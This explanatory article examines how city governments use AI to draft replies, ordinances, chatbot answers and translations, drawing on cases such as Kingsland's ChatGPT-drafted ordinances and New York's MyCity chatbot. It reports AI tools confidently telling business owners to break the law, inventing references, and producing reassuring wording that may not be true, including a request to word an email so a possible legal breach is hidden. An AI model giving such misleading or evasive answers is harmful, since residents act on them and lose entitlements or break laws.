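> You asked us to give streets like yours more priority. Yours is already in the top group, so the trouble was the gap of more than four hours between plows. Our street supervisor will review that on Friday, and I will write to you next week to tell you what we decide.
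>
> I'm sorry you had to turn back.
>
> Carol Pruitt, Public Works
> (direct phone number)

The employee personally added the name, the apology and the promise to write again. A promise should come from the person who has to keep it. If Public Works had found that no plow reached the street, the employee would have had to admit that in the reply, and a prompt asking ChatGPT to mention that crews were out would not have produced that admission.

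The tool saves little time on a single letter, since an employee who has the facts in a list could write this reply unaided in five or ten minutes. It probably saves more when 40 people write about the same storm and staff can adapt one checked set of facts to each person's questions. Franklin said that "Wordsmithing isn't everybody's strength," and the tool may also help employees who know the answer but struggle to put it in writing.

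### Do residents prefer AI's wording?

A study of real government replies in China suggests that they can. Zhang and Nie (2025), in *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, took 20 exchanges from a national message board where people write to local leaders. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite the officials' replies to make them clearer, politer and more empathetic. Each of 220 citizens then rated six replies, three original and three rewritten, on five-point scales. Rewriting raised the scores on every measure, though clarity improved least:

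| Measure | Average gain, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Politeness | 0.34 |
| Satisfaction with the content | 0.28 |
| Trust in government | 0.27 |
| Empathy | 0.27 |
| Feeling heard | 0.24 |
| Clarity | 0.10 |

The participants did not know that AI had reworded anything, and they judged answers to other people's messages. Almost three quarters of them were 35 or younger, and nearly nine in ten had a degree.

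The replies also started out as officials' answers, which already contained the substance. GPT-4o's instructions let it offer reassurance, where appropriate, by outlining the steps the government was taking. Readers would find that comforting whether or not anyone was taking those steps, and the study measured their impressions, not the replies' accuracy. The Bellingham sentence about multiple trips is the same kind of reassurance. The results are a fair argument for letting AI reword a complete and correct answer, but not for letting it generate one from a single line of instruction.

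### Whether anyone is listening

The mayors defend AI drafting mainly as a way to save time and money. Franklin points to Washington's 1% cap on property tax increases and says Everett's communications team, which had lost staff, was among the first to embrace AI. Lund considers replies to constituents an acceptable use "for efficiency reasons", with an employee still applying judgment after the draft. Don Burdick, Bellingham's IT director, says residents email many questions they could have Googled, and answering those with AI frees staff for more important projects.

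Franke (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Assist With Central Oregon Government Work* that local governments in Central Oregon also say chatbots have saved them hours of work, though these are the governments' own impressions. They do have a problem, because technology has made it much easier to write to officials than to answer. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) describes this problem in the US Congress, where contact buttons and email templates have increased the volume of mail but legislators have had no similar help in replying.

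Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejects the practice altogether. She argues that a language model's output is "not text that anybody has accountability for" and has no intent to communicate behind it. She sympathizes with overworked civil servants but thinks governments should hire more of them. She also worries that employees who rely on chatbots will lose confidence in their own ability to write these letters.

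Lund reads AI drafts "top to bottom", changes a word or two, and considers the result her own word once she signs it. This is reasonable, since mayors also answer for their ghostwritten letters, but the signer has to know whether the text is true. For example, an official can't vouch for a sentence about plows without having asked where they went.

Cities also learn what is going wrong by reading and answering complaints. An employee who has to explain why a priority street was impassable at rush hour may discover a gap in the plowing schedule that they might miss if they pasted the complaint into a chatbot. Using a chatbot to summarize comments carries a similar risk. Everett staff asked ChatGPT for the main themes in public comments on the city's draft comprehensive plan. It put 29 comments in a "high growth" category and reported "significant concerns" about the pace of development. The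 employee caught the mistake by looking through the 29 comments, which mostly supported more housing.

Staff who write replies themselves often fail to listen too. Public Digital's *Why the UK Government correspondence system fails citizens* (2026), by a former civil servant who drafted about 100 letters for ministers, describes how staff assembled letters from bullet points cleared for public use. The bullet points explained and championed existing policy, and the letters often answered only part of the question or none of it. The only performance measure the government publishes for this work is speed, so the snowplow reply, sent the same evening, would have counted as a success. Departments met their target of 20 working days in 71% of cases in 2025.

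The essay warns that AI will amplify the way an office already works. The Education Department's tool may be an example, because it draws on briefing packs of "standard lines" and could repeat them accurately without answering the letter.

Burdick's argument about Googling is strongest for questions with a fixed answer, such as the price of a parking permit, because few people will care who wrote the reply if the figure is right. It is much weaker for complaints, where the resident wants somebody to consider what happened and perhaps act on it. Garcia, who works in customer service, takes pride in helping customers person to person and said, "I don't know why I would replace that."

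Some residents now use AI as well. Lund and Franklin both mentioned this in defense of their own staff, and Lund said that people sometimes forget to delete the prompt. Zhang and Nie had GPT-4o soften citizens' letters before 214 civil servants rated them. The civil servants found the softened letters clearer and much politer, but for complaints, their rating of how much empathy the reply needed fell from 3.50 to 3.24. Across all kinds of message, the declines in empathy and perceived urgency were not statistically significant.

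## Checking a draft before it is sent

Mayor Lund checks an AI draft by reading it from top to bottom. This is a good way to find a clumsy sentence or a tone that will annoy people, but someone has to check the fee schedule to find a wrong parking fee. City policies use the term "human review" for both reading a draft and looking up its facts, and they differ in how clearly they ask staff to look up the facts.

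### What the cities require

The City of Seattle has required a person to review generative AI output before each official use since its first permanent policy on the technology. Departments must document their review processes and show how they conducted the review. A department might do this by writing one procedure for all its letters, or by noting for each letter who checked it and against what. Individual notes take more work, but if a letter quotes the wrong fee, the department can use the note to see whether anyone checked the fee schedule, which a general procedure would not show.

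The City of San José requires staff to fact-check AI text "via multiple sources", preferably official city documents and peer-reviewed journals, though a supervisor can suggest others, such as newspapers. Facts in memos, posts and other official messages should come with a link or citation that the public could find. Staff have to find these sources themselves, because ChatGPT can invent them. If a use could affect someone's rights or access to services, several people should review it.

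Which sources are used to check a draft matters more than how many there are. Eastfield's old $10 fee might appear on the permit page, in a newsletter and on a neighborhood association's site, all copied from the same schedule. If the council raised the fee in July, all three are wrong. Only the council's current schedule can confirm the fee.

The City and County of San Francisco focuses on the reviewer, which is why it has a rule on deep subject expertise. Even for internal summaries, staff should use only material they already know, so that they can spot problems. They must check every factual claim, link and reference, and they may not rely on AI to review legal or regulatory questions. Experts are especially useful for noticing what a draft leaves out. Someone from another office could confirm Eastfield's price from the fee schedule but wouldn't know to ask about the limit of four permits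 a year. But experts often check from memory, and they may remember last year's fee.

Boston leaves most decisions about how to check a draft to its trained employees. That suits a city whose employees write thousands of different things, but an employee with 40 emails waiting may decide that a quick read is enough.

Bias is harder to check than facts, as GovTech noted when San José published its first guidelines in 2023. An employee reading one letter cannot tell whether the tool writes more helpfully to people in some neighborhoods than in others, because that would require comparing many letters.

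### The Kingsland emails

Kingsland had no written policy on AI. Its city manager, Lee Spell, gave Transformer 1,974 ChatGPT sessions, which show in unusual detail how one official reviewed what the tool wrote.

Spell told Transformer that a person reviews every ordinance. If ChatGPT's text meets Kingsland's needs without editing, the city uses it as written, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). This is reasonable, since changing words for the sake of it improves nothing, but it depends on the reviewer being able to tell whether the text needs editing.

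Kingsland's data center ordinance suggests that drafts were not always checked carefully. On December 23, 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT rules that another Georgia county had proposed and asked for a version for Kingsland, which it produced in under a minute. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 in March, after one member praised the work of whoever had put it together. It restricted large data centers to light and "heavy industrial" zones, but Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). The phrase may have come from the other county's rules. Comparing the draft with the city's list of zoning districts would have revealed the mistake.

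The council had also not held the public hearing that Georgia law requires before zoning decisions. Eleven days after the vote, a businessman asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centers. In April, Spell met Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, a local river protection group, and learned about the missing hearing. Later that day, while drafting a follow-up email to Floore, Spell asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the emails as replies to outraged constituents, but Raw Story names Floore as the recipient.

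Spell maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary. An official who believes that has a fair reason not to write a confession, and a city attorney would probably have given the same advice. The trouble is what such a request does to the review that follows. Suppose the reworded email had read:

> Thank you for meeting with me today. We value your input on the data center standards and are looking at further opportunities for public engagement.

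That text is invented, but every statement in it could be true. San José's search through several sources would find no errors. A Seattle department could record that someone had reviewed the email. San Francisco's expert would notice that it never mentions the hearing, but in Kingsland the person who knew most about the hearing wanted the wording changed. Checking the statements in a message cannot catch evasion, because the problem is what the writer left out.

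The city was more open a few weeks later. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) reported that the city proposed in a public notice to suspend the ordinance for 90 days, and that Spell apologized for an "unintentional procedural oversight". The council was to vote on May 11, and the city promised more chances for public comment. The city also wrote that it was considering whether further steps "could have or should have been taken" before adoption. However, the passages that News4JAX quoted do not mention a hearing, so a resident who read only those would learn that some procedure had gone wrong but not that the public had missed its chance to speak.

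The council later rescinded the ordinance, according to Downing (2026), in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*.

### How three minutes of review went

Spell's sessions on a water ordinance show the review in more detail. In October 2025, he asked ChatGPT for rules on backflow, dirty water running back into the supply pipes. ChatGPT produced a draft and offered to turn it into a complete ordinance. Spell answered "yes" 40 seconds later. ChatGPT then offered a resolution setting the fees, followed by a guide for city staff and water customers, and Spell said yes to both. The whole session took about three minutes, according to *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?* (Guillaud, 2026).

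The city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later. Its water superintendent, the obvious person to ask before the vote, told Transformer's reporter that the package's $25 annual registration fee should have been a one-time charge. He didn't recognize another of the fees, Downing reports.

When the reporter asked what certain terms in a different resolution referred to, Spell said someone would have to ask GPT where they came from, which suggests that nobody had checked them. A planning official from another county read Kingsland's rules for tiny houses, which ChatGPT had drafted, and found many of them vague. One set a minimum distance but did not make clear whether to measure it from the nearest house or the property line. A reviewer reading for sense could easily miss that, because the rule seems clear until someone tries to apply it.

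The way ChatGPT ended its replies may have made things worse by drawing attention away from the text already on the screen. According to Guillaud, more than half of its replies to Spell from April 2025 ended by suggesting a next step. Spell did not always accept, and he was doing several people's jobs. His use had also grown, from a few sessions a week in 2024, many of them for editing emails, to several exchanges almost every working day in the spring of 2025. Someone who has watched a tool improve hundreds of emails has good reason to trust its prose, and may also come to trust the fees it states.

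Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Transformer that she sees public employees using output without "reading it, reviewing it, adapting it to their local context". Kingsland's errors were mostly failures to adapt the text, which was competent but did not quite match the city.

### Invented sources

In March 2025, the newspaper iTromsø checked the references in a report by the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø on reorganizing its schools and kindergartens, and found that most of the works did not exist. One was a book credited to a real education researcher who had never written it. The municipality admitted that staff had used AI, and it paused its consultation with residents.

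A false reference that credits a real researcher with an invented book is easy to miss in a read-through. The title sounds like the researcher's work, so readers who know the field a little are especially likely to trust it. But this is one of the easiest errors to check for, since a library catalogue will show in seconds whether the book exists.

In 2025, West Midlands Police in England advised a safety group led by Birmingham City Council, which barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. The police had cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, another English club, that never took place. They could have caught the error by checking a fixture list. When Members of Parliament questioned the force, its chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first denied that it had used AI. In January 2026, he admitted that the false match had come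 from Microsoft Copilot and apologized, and he retired soon afterwards.

Neither document was a letter or a social media post. Invented facts in everyday messages are probably more common than the reported cases suggest. A journalist will check the references in a plan to close schools, but a resident who gets a wrong date in an email has no reason to suspect a chatbot and may turn up on the wrong day.

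### Why careful people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers usually measure it by planting errors in AI advice and seeing how many people follow them.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested how errors in ChatGPT's advice affected 44 doctors in Pakistan, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They worked through six written patient cases with the advice available. Half received sound advice on every case, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors on three. Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment.

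The trial was small, but its participants were close to San Francisco's ideal reviewers. They knew the subject deeply, had learned that the tool makes mistakes, and were free to ignore its advice. Their expertise did not close the gap. It may well have narrowed it, but the trial had no group of laypeople for comparison.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested ordinary participants on reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. These participants were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without a chatbot when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not remove the pattern.

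*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) probably has the most useful finding for a city manager. In the study, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a data-labeling task. Some also had to correct each error they flagged, and this extra work made them engage less and accept more wrong suggestions. People who were skeptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who liked it.

An employee can approve a doubtful draft with one click, but questioning a detail such as snowplowing times means calling Public Works and waiting for an answer. In a busy office, this rewards employees who don't notice possible errors. Managers can change that by making facts quick to check, for example by keeping a current fee schedule one click away and naming a contact in each department.

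These participants were using their own judgment on hard questions, not checking a letter against a document, which made it easier for a confidently worded wrong answer from an AI to mislead them. An employee with the fee schedule open only has to see whether two numbers match. This is the best argument for a checking procedure that has employees look things up rather than one that tells them to read carefully.

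### Checking a letter line by line

Take the 66-year-old woman from earlier who wants to know whether she qualifies for a discount on her water bill. Suppose she lives in Eastfield and also asks whether the discount would cover the bill she has just received. An employee gives the question to a city-approved tool, which drafts this:

> Thank you for contacting us about the senior water discount. Residents over 67 receive 20% off their bill. You can apply online at any time, and the discount will appear on your next bill.

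The employee marks every statement that could be wrong and looks for a document or person that can confirm or correct it. These three sentences contain five such statements.

| Claim in the draft | Where the employee checked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residents over 67 qualify | Rate resolution adopted by the council | Wrong. The limit is 65 |
| The discount is 20% of the bill | Rate resolution | Wrong. It is 20% of the water charge, and the bill also includes a sewer charge |
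| She can apply online | Billing office's application page | Right |
| She can apply at any time | Application form | Wrong. Applications close on March 31 each year |
| The discount starts with the next bill | Billing supervisor | Right only if the office approves her application by the 15th |

It helps to write down the figure from the source before rereading the draft, because an employee who starts from the draft's "67" may skim the resolution for something that seems to confirm it. If a claim has no source, the employee should cut it or ask the department about it.

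Then the employee has to look for what is missing, and the draft is no help with that. There are two places to look. One is the resident's own email, which asked about the current bill, and the draft never answers. The other is the source, read for conditions that might apply to her. The resolution limits the discount to households with incomes under $40,000, which the woman needs to know before she fills in a form. The corrected letter might read:

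> You are old enough for the senior discount, which starts at 65. You also need a household income under $40,000. The discount takes 20% off the water charge but not the sewer charge. We can't apply it to the bill you already have. If that bill is hard to pay, call me and I can set up a payment plan. To get the discount on your next bill, please apply online this week, because we need to approve your application by the 15th.

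The employee can also test for evasion by writing down, in one plain sentence, what the resident would most want to know, and checking whether the letter says it. Here the sentence is "The discount won't help with this bill." In Kingsland it might have been "We did not hold a public hearing, and the law may have required one." If the sentence is true and the writer would rather leave it out, someone else should read the message before it is sent.

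AI can help check a draft by listing its claims or comparing it with a page the employee has pasted in, and fatigue won't affect its work on the fortieth letter. But it shouldn't be used to verify a fact when it has no source to check against. If an employee asks a chatbot whether the age limit is 67, it may confirm the number even if it is wrong, and a second chatbot trained on much the same text may do the same.

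Most replies need only one checker. A second person should read anything that affects someone's money, rights or access to services, anything about safety, and any message in which the city defends its own conduct. That person should get the resident's email and the sources along with the draft. Without the email and sources, they can't check the letter and may trust it because it is polished and a colleague has approved it. For an evacuation notice, the quickest second check is to read the place, time and route back over the phone to the emergency staff who supplied them.

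The AI Governance Institute suggests that a reviewer make at least one documented edit, comment or sign-off before approving an AI draft. That would create a record, but an employee could comply by changing a comma. The list of claims with a source beside each is a better record, and the employee has to produce it anyway.

A city the size of Kingsland may not have a second person in the office to check a draft. Spell could still have called the water superintendent, who recognized the mistake in the annual fee when a reporter asked about it.

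### What checking costs

Suppose that a city sends 1,000 replies a month, and that 8% of its AI drafts contain an error. That makes 80 faulty drafts. If reviewers catch 70% of them, 24 wrong replies still reach residents. If they catch 90%, 8 do. In general, with *N* replies, an error rate *e* and a catch rate *c*, the number of wrong replies sent is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

Checking drafts more carefully reduces the time AI saves. Suppose a city sends 1,000 replies a month and an employee needs 12 minutes to write each one unaided, or 200 hours in total. With AI, writing the prompt takes 2 minutes. A 4-minute review brings the total to 6 minutes a reply and saves 100 hours a month. An 8-minute review brings it to 10 minutes and saves only 33 hours, and a 10-minute review saves no time.

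If the 4-minute review catches 70% of errors and the 8-minute review catches 90%, the city can compare its choices, including a second quick reader for every letter:

| Review of each reply | Wrong replies sent per month | Hours saved per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person, 4 minutes | 24 | 100 |
| One person, 8 minutes | 8 | 33 |
| Two people, 4 minutes each, missing different errors | 7 | 33 |
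| Two people, 4 minutes each, the second finding half of what the first missed | 12 | 33 |

A second reader probably makes many of the same mistakes as the first, because both read the same fluent text and are likely to trust it in the same places. Adding one therefore helps less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. Under these assumptions, one person who looks things up does better than two who skim.

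Moving from the quick review to the careful one prevents 16 wrong replies and takes 67 more hours, or a little over four hours for each error prevented. That is a lot of time to prevent a wrong date for leaf collection, but it is worth spending to prevent a letter that makes an elderly woman give up a discount she could have had for the rest of her life. So the city should spend more time reviewing replies in which an error would do more harm. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 replies concern money or services, and errors are equally common in all replies. With 8-minute reviews for those 200 and 4-minute reviews for the others, the city still saves 87 hours a month. The number of wrong replies about money or services falls from about five a month to between one and two.

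Staff also make mistakes when they write without AI. If Eastfield's staff got 2% of their own letters wrong, they would send 20 wrong replies a month. A quick review of AI drafts, which lets 24 through, would then be slightly worse for residents, and reviewers would need to catch at least 75% of the wrong drafts to do no worse than staff writing on their own. If staff got 4% wrong, even the quick review would be an improvement. Few cities can make this comparison with real figures, because a city can't learn how many errors its reviewers miss unless somebody checks a sample of replies after they are sent.

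Part of the 12 minutes goes into finding the facts. If looking up the rules takes 5 minutes, an employee can't do it within a 4-minute review, so some of the 100 hours saved are hours that staff used to spend checking whether the letter was true.

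## Chatbots and translations that no one checks first

An employee who drafts a letter with AI can catch a wrong fee before the letter reaches a resident. No one reviews a chatbot's answers or the machine translations on a city web page before the public reads them, so a city has to do its checking at other times. Before launch, it can choose the source documents, test the answers and block some topics. After launch, it can read samples of the conversations and make sure that people can reach an employee.

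A chatbot can also spread a mistake further than an employee can. An employee who is wrong about parking permits will put the mistake into a few letters before a colleague notices, while a chatbot can repeat it to everyone who asks.

### New York's chatbot for business owners

New York City's MyCity chatbot ran from October 2023 to early 2026, and journalists and auditors documented its failures in unusual detail. Mayor Eric Adams launched it as a pilot for people starting or running a business. It used Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 pages of city business information, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023).

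At the launch, Adams said that a tool that searched the whole internet would pick up misinformation, but that the city had confined this one to pages it knew to be right, so users would get "the accurate and correct information". He also promised, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023), that the city would connect people to a human being if the bot couldn't help. His argument for limiting the sources is the usual case for grounding, but it was only half right, because the city could control the pages but not what the model concluded from them.

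The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, published its tests of the bot on March 29, 2024. Its reporters asked whether landlords had to accept tenants with Section 8 vouchers, which provide federal rent assistance, and the bot answered no. New York forbids landlords to turn tenants away over where their money comes from, and exempts only small buildings that the owner or the owner's relatives live in. The bot also answered that employers could take their workers' tips and that restaurants could refuse cash, though the city council had banned this in 2020. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a reprint of the article, also reports errors about work schedules and funeral prices, and similar ones in other languages. Rosalind Black, housing director at the legal aid organization Legal Services NYC, tried the bot too. It told her that the city had no limits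 on residential rents, although many New York apartments are rent-stabilized.

The answers also varied from one try to the next. One reporter got the correct answer about vouchers, but when ten of The Markup's staff each asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. A city employee who tested the question once could have gotten the right answer and stopped testing.

The bot was still giving false answers days later, including that an employer could fire a worker who complained about sexual harassment and that a restaurant could serve cheese with rat bites in it (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses*).

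### How the tips answer went wrong

Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) reprinted the chatbot's full answer about tips. The answer began, "Yes, you can take a cut of your worker's tips," and cited the city's page on payroll and tip reporting for two rules: employees who receive $20 or more a month in tips must report them to their employer, and the employer must report them in turn. It concluded from these rules that the employer may take a portion of the tips.

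The page is genuine, but it is about reporting tips, and those two rules don't determine who keeps the money. Section 196-d of New York's labor law forbids employers to demand or accept any part of a tip left for an employee. Employers can sometimes count tips toward the minimum wage, but they still can't keep any.

The software most likely searched for pages resembling the question and found a payroll page full of the words "employer" and "tips". The model then wrote an answer from what the search returned. The page with the rule may have ranked lower or been missing from the collection. A person would probably have noticed that the payroll page didn't answer the question. The bot should have replied that it couldn't find the rule and given the phone number of an office that could answer.

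Following the link would not have helped a hurried restaurant owner much, because it led to an official page about reporting tips that the owner might easily have taken as confirmation. Anyone who tests a chatbot therefore has to read the cited page and check that it supports the chatbot's conclusion, not just that the page exists.

### The pilot defense

Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but left the bot online. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the bot to MapQuest, an online map service that made many mistakes before it improved. The city's technology office pointed out that the bot had given thousands of people accurate answers.

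This defense has some merit. Developers can't foresee everything people will ask, and business owners who get no answer from the city will ask a friend or a general chatbot, and either may be wrong too. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, compared answers from models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with official sources. It found many correct answers but uneven quality on specialized subjects, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. If a city's own tool does better, residents gain from it despite its mistakes.

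But New York launched its bot without publishing any evidence that it did better, and it gave people good reason to believe the answers. The bot's page described it as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information", with a small note that it might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". Jevin West, a professor at the University of Washington, told Offenhartz that people give government a different level of trust and that officials should consider what happens to someone who follows bad advice. Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, had made a similar argument a few weeks earlier. He praised the bot for earning people's trust and told a panel that government could not risk losing that trust "even one time".

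After the article appeared, the city rewrote the warning. The new version called the bot a beta product and asked users to double-check its answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* reports that when reporters then asked the bot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes.

Even a well-placed disclaimer applies equally to every answer, so a restaurant owner can't use it to work out that the chatbot is right about permits but wrong about tips. It doesn't protect owners who ignore it, and those who take it seriously have to look everything up again, so the chatbot saves them little time.

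Calling New York's chatbot a pilot does not excuse its mistakes, because the pilot was not small, short or closely watched. *Entrepreneur* found the bot featured on the home page of the city's business site, and the city kept it in beta for more than two years. Officials eventually told auditors they had no plans to move it out of beta.

The city improved some answers and appears to have narrowed the range of questions the bot would answer. In March 2025, it added articles from 311, the city's general information service, to the bot's sources.

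### What the auditors found

On December 30, 2025, city comptroller Brad Lander published an audit of the whole MyCity portal, on which the city had spent more than $100 million. The chatbot was a small part of that spending, and building its foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

The auditors asked the bot ordinary questions about city procedures, repeated questions that journalists had found it answered incorrectly, and tested it with inappropriate content and in languages other than English. They also read the weekly reports of the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), the agency that ran it.

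The auditors asked the bot whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line. It first replied that it had no information because its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics, even though trash collection is one of those topics. When the auditors asked again, it gave a detailed answer.

Small changes in wording also affected the chatbot's answers. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), a question about summer camp for a "kid 5 year old" drew no useful reply, but the same question about a "5 year old kid" did. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. The auditors noted that this could hurt people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language. The fault is more serious because a chatbot is supposed to spare these residents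 from struggling through long official pages.

OTI's own staff had looked at 48 questions that the bot should have answered, and it had left 23 unanswered, including who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare. The audit's examples are mostly refusals and inconsistencies, and none is as dangerous as the advice about tips. Tighter topic limits may explain both the refusals and the absence of equally dangerous advice, since a filter that blocks risky questions will also block some harmless ones.

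OTI replied that the bot was more than 95% accurate every week, had almost no hallucinations, and received negative feedback on about 2.25% of its responses. The auditors disputed both percentages.

The auditors and OTI disagree about user feedback because they divide by different numbers. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 people rated an answer with a thumbs up or down, 50 of them negatively. The auditors divided 50 by the 70 ratings to get 71%. Dividing by 2,200 questions instead gives 2.3%, close to OTI's figure, but this counts everyone who didn't leave a rating as satisfied. The auditors' method relies on about 3% of the questions, and annoyed people are probably more likely to leave a rating. Neither figure measures how many answers were right.

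OTI calculated the bot's accuracy rate by dividing by the number of prompts it had recorded instead of the number of questions people had asked. Using the number of questions, the auditors calculated weekly rates between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. They made no overall estimate from their own tests and cautioned that the results could not be generalized to all of the bot's answers. The city therefore ran the bot for two years without an accuracy rate that both OTI and the auditors accepted.

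The auditors recommended red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. OTI said it already did this and rejected the recommendation, along with the other six in the audit. As evidence, it supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023, before the 311 articles were added. In its full reply, which the New York City Comptroller (2025) published as an addendum, OTI accused the auditors of lacking technical expertise. Some of its complaints about how they judged the project's management may be fair, but the summary was weak evidence because the bot was answering from different sources in 2025.

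Zohran Mamdani became mayor on January 1, 2026. On January 28, at a press conference about a $12 billion budget gap, he called the bot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, though he conceded that cutting it would not close the gap. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by February 4 and left a message saying the beta test had ended. The shutdown stopped the wrong answers, but business owners still had to search the 2,000 pages that Adams had built the bot to save them from reading.

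### What other chatbots show

Few cities publish test results for their chatbots. Bill Maurer, a dean at the University of California, Irvine, said in June that municipal oversight still focused on "basic operational metrics" and did not cover whether the systems help residents (UC Irvine, 2026). His university is developing evaluation tools for city chatbots.

Katryna Peart, who researches AI governance in local government, tested three bots for Route Fifty's *I tested 3 city AI chatbots. Here's what they actually do* (2026). When she asked Denver's what the city was doing about homelessness, it replied, "What is the address of the issue?" The bot in Winter Haven, Florida, couldn't discuss crime but did report that police had removed 25 unlawful campsites. Atlanta's was a keyword search, and when Peart asked it about overpolicing, it returned instructions for changing an address with the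 Municipal Court.

Peart sees the campsite figure as a political choice by whoever set up the bot. It may have a more ordinary cause, such as a city web page that mentions campsites and no page about crime. Either way, a resident would take the answer as the city's position, and the city's leaders may never have seen it. A few questions to each bot can't show how often the bots fail, but they exposed problems that the cities could have found just as easily.

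National governments have published more. Canada's AI Answers responds to questions using only federal websites. It searches for pages and downloads them when someone asks, so a correction to a page reaches the next answer. Canada.ca (2025) gives the results of three trials:

| | June–July 2025 | October–November 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions asked | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
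| Accuracy | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Positive user feedback | 88% | 77% | 65% |

Government experts, including staff of the departments responsible for the pages, graded a sample of the answers. The sample in the last trial was 1,155 questions, and an automated scorer graded 174 of them that resembled ones already graded. Canada.ca gives the first trial's sample both as 800 questions and as 13% of the total, which would be about 230. The smaller number fits its overall totals better.

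In Canada.ca's trials, user feedback got worse as measured accuracy improved. Canada.ca attributes the drop in the last trial to more complex topics. People may also dislike a correct answer, such as being told they don't qualify for a benefit. This is a good reason not to substitute ratings for grading the answers, as both sides in New York's dispute came close to doing.

Answers counted as accurate can still have faults. In the second trial, 5% of the graded answers contained errors and 80.5% were "golden", meaning fully correct and useful. The remaining 14.5% contained no outright error but still had something wrong with them, often a link to a general topic page instead of the page the person needed.

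Grading the answers also improved the websites. Canada's employment department found outdated instructions for submitting forms, which had presumably misled people who never used the chatbot.

The British government's assistant, GOV.UK Chat, has a lower score on what looks like a stricter standard. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published guidance, so an answer that covers only part of a question fails. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The assistant answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies only to questions it answers, about 79 of every 100 people with a question within its scope get an accurate answer, 9 get a flawed one and 12 get none.

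Some of those 12 used to get no answer because their question was ambiguous, so the developers had the assistant ask what they meant. People also wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal records. The service can't yet transfer them to one, although its developers are working on it. Adams promised New Yorkers a similar transfer in 2023.

Most cities can't match the budgets of these national services. But the services' accuracy tests mainly require time from people who know the rules, and cities already employ such people.

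### Translations that staff cannot read

A translation can be harder to check than a chatbot's answer. The employee who publishes a notice often can't read the Vietnamese version, and the resident who needs that version can't read the English one. An error can go unnoticed until a resident misses a deadline because of it.

Suppose Eastfield sends a notice that says "You have a balance of $140," and a tool translates it into Spanish as "Tiene un saldo de $140." The grammar is correct, but *saldo* is also the everyday word for the credit left on a prepaid phone, so a resident might think the city is holding $140 for them. "Debe $140" ("You owe $140") would be clear. Staff sometimes check a translation by having the tool turn it back into English. Here they would get "You have a balance of $140" and conclude that the translation was fine.

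The City of Boston requires its language office's consent for AI translations of vital documents, so the decision lies with people who know the harm a bad translation can do rather than with a department in a hurry to publish.

San José's first guidelines, in July 2023, prohibited staff from translating with generative AI, as Cities Today reported. The city became more permissive in April 2025, when it moved translation to its high-risk category, and its guidelines now rely partly on a warning label. As with New York's disclaimer, readers can't tell from the label which sentence to doubt. A label is worth having if it is in the reader's language and includes a phone number where someone speaks that language.

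The DC Office of Human Rights (2023) accepts automatic translation of agency web pages, with a disclaimer, but wants professionals to translate the documents those pages link to. It also tells agencies to have qualified human translators review the automatic translations.

Measured error rates for city translations are hard to find. In Canada's first trial, accuracy was lower in the 19 languages other than English and French in which people asked questions. After improvements, graders in the second trial scored 94 answers in 22 such languages and found results similar to those in English and French. That is encouraging, but it is only about four answers per language, so a tool could be poor at Somali, for example, without the average showing it. The system also translates each question into English and the answer back again, and either translation could change the meaning.

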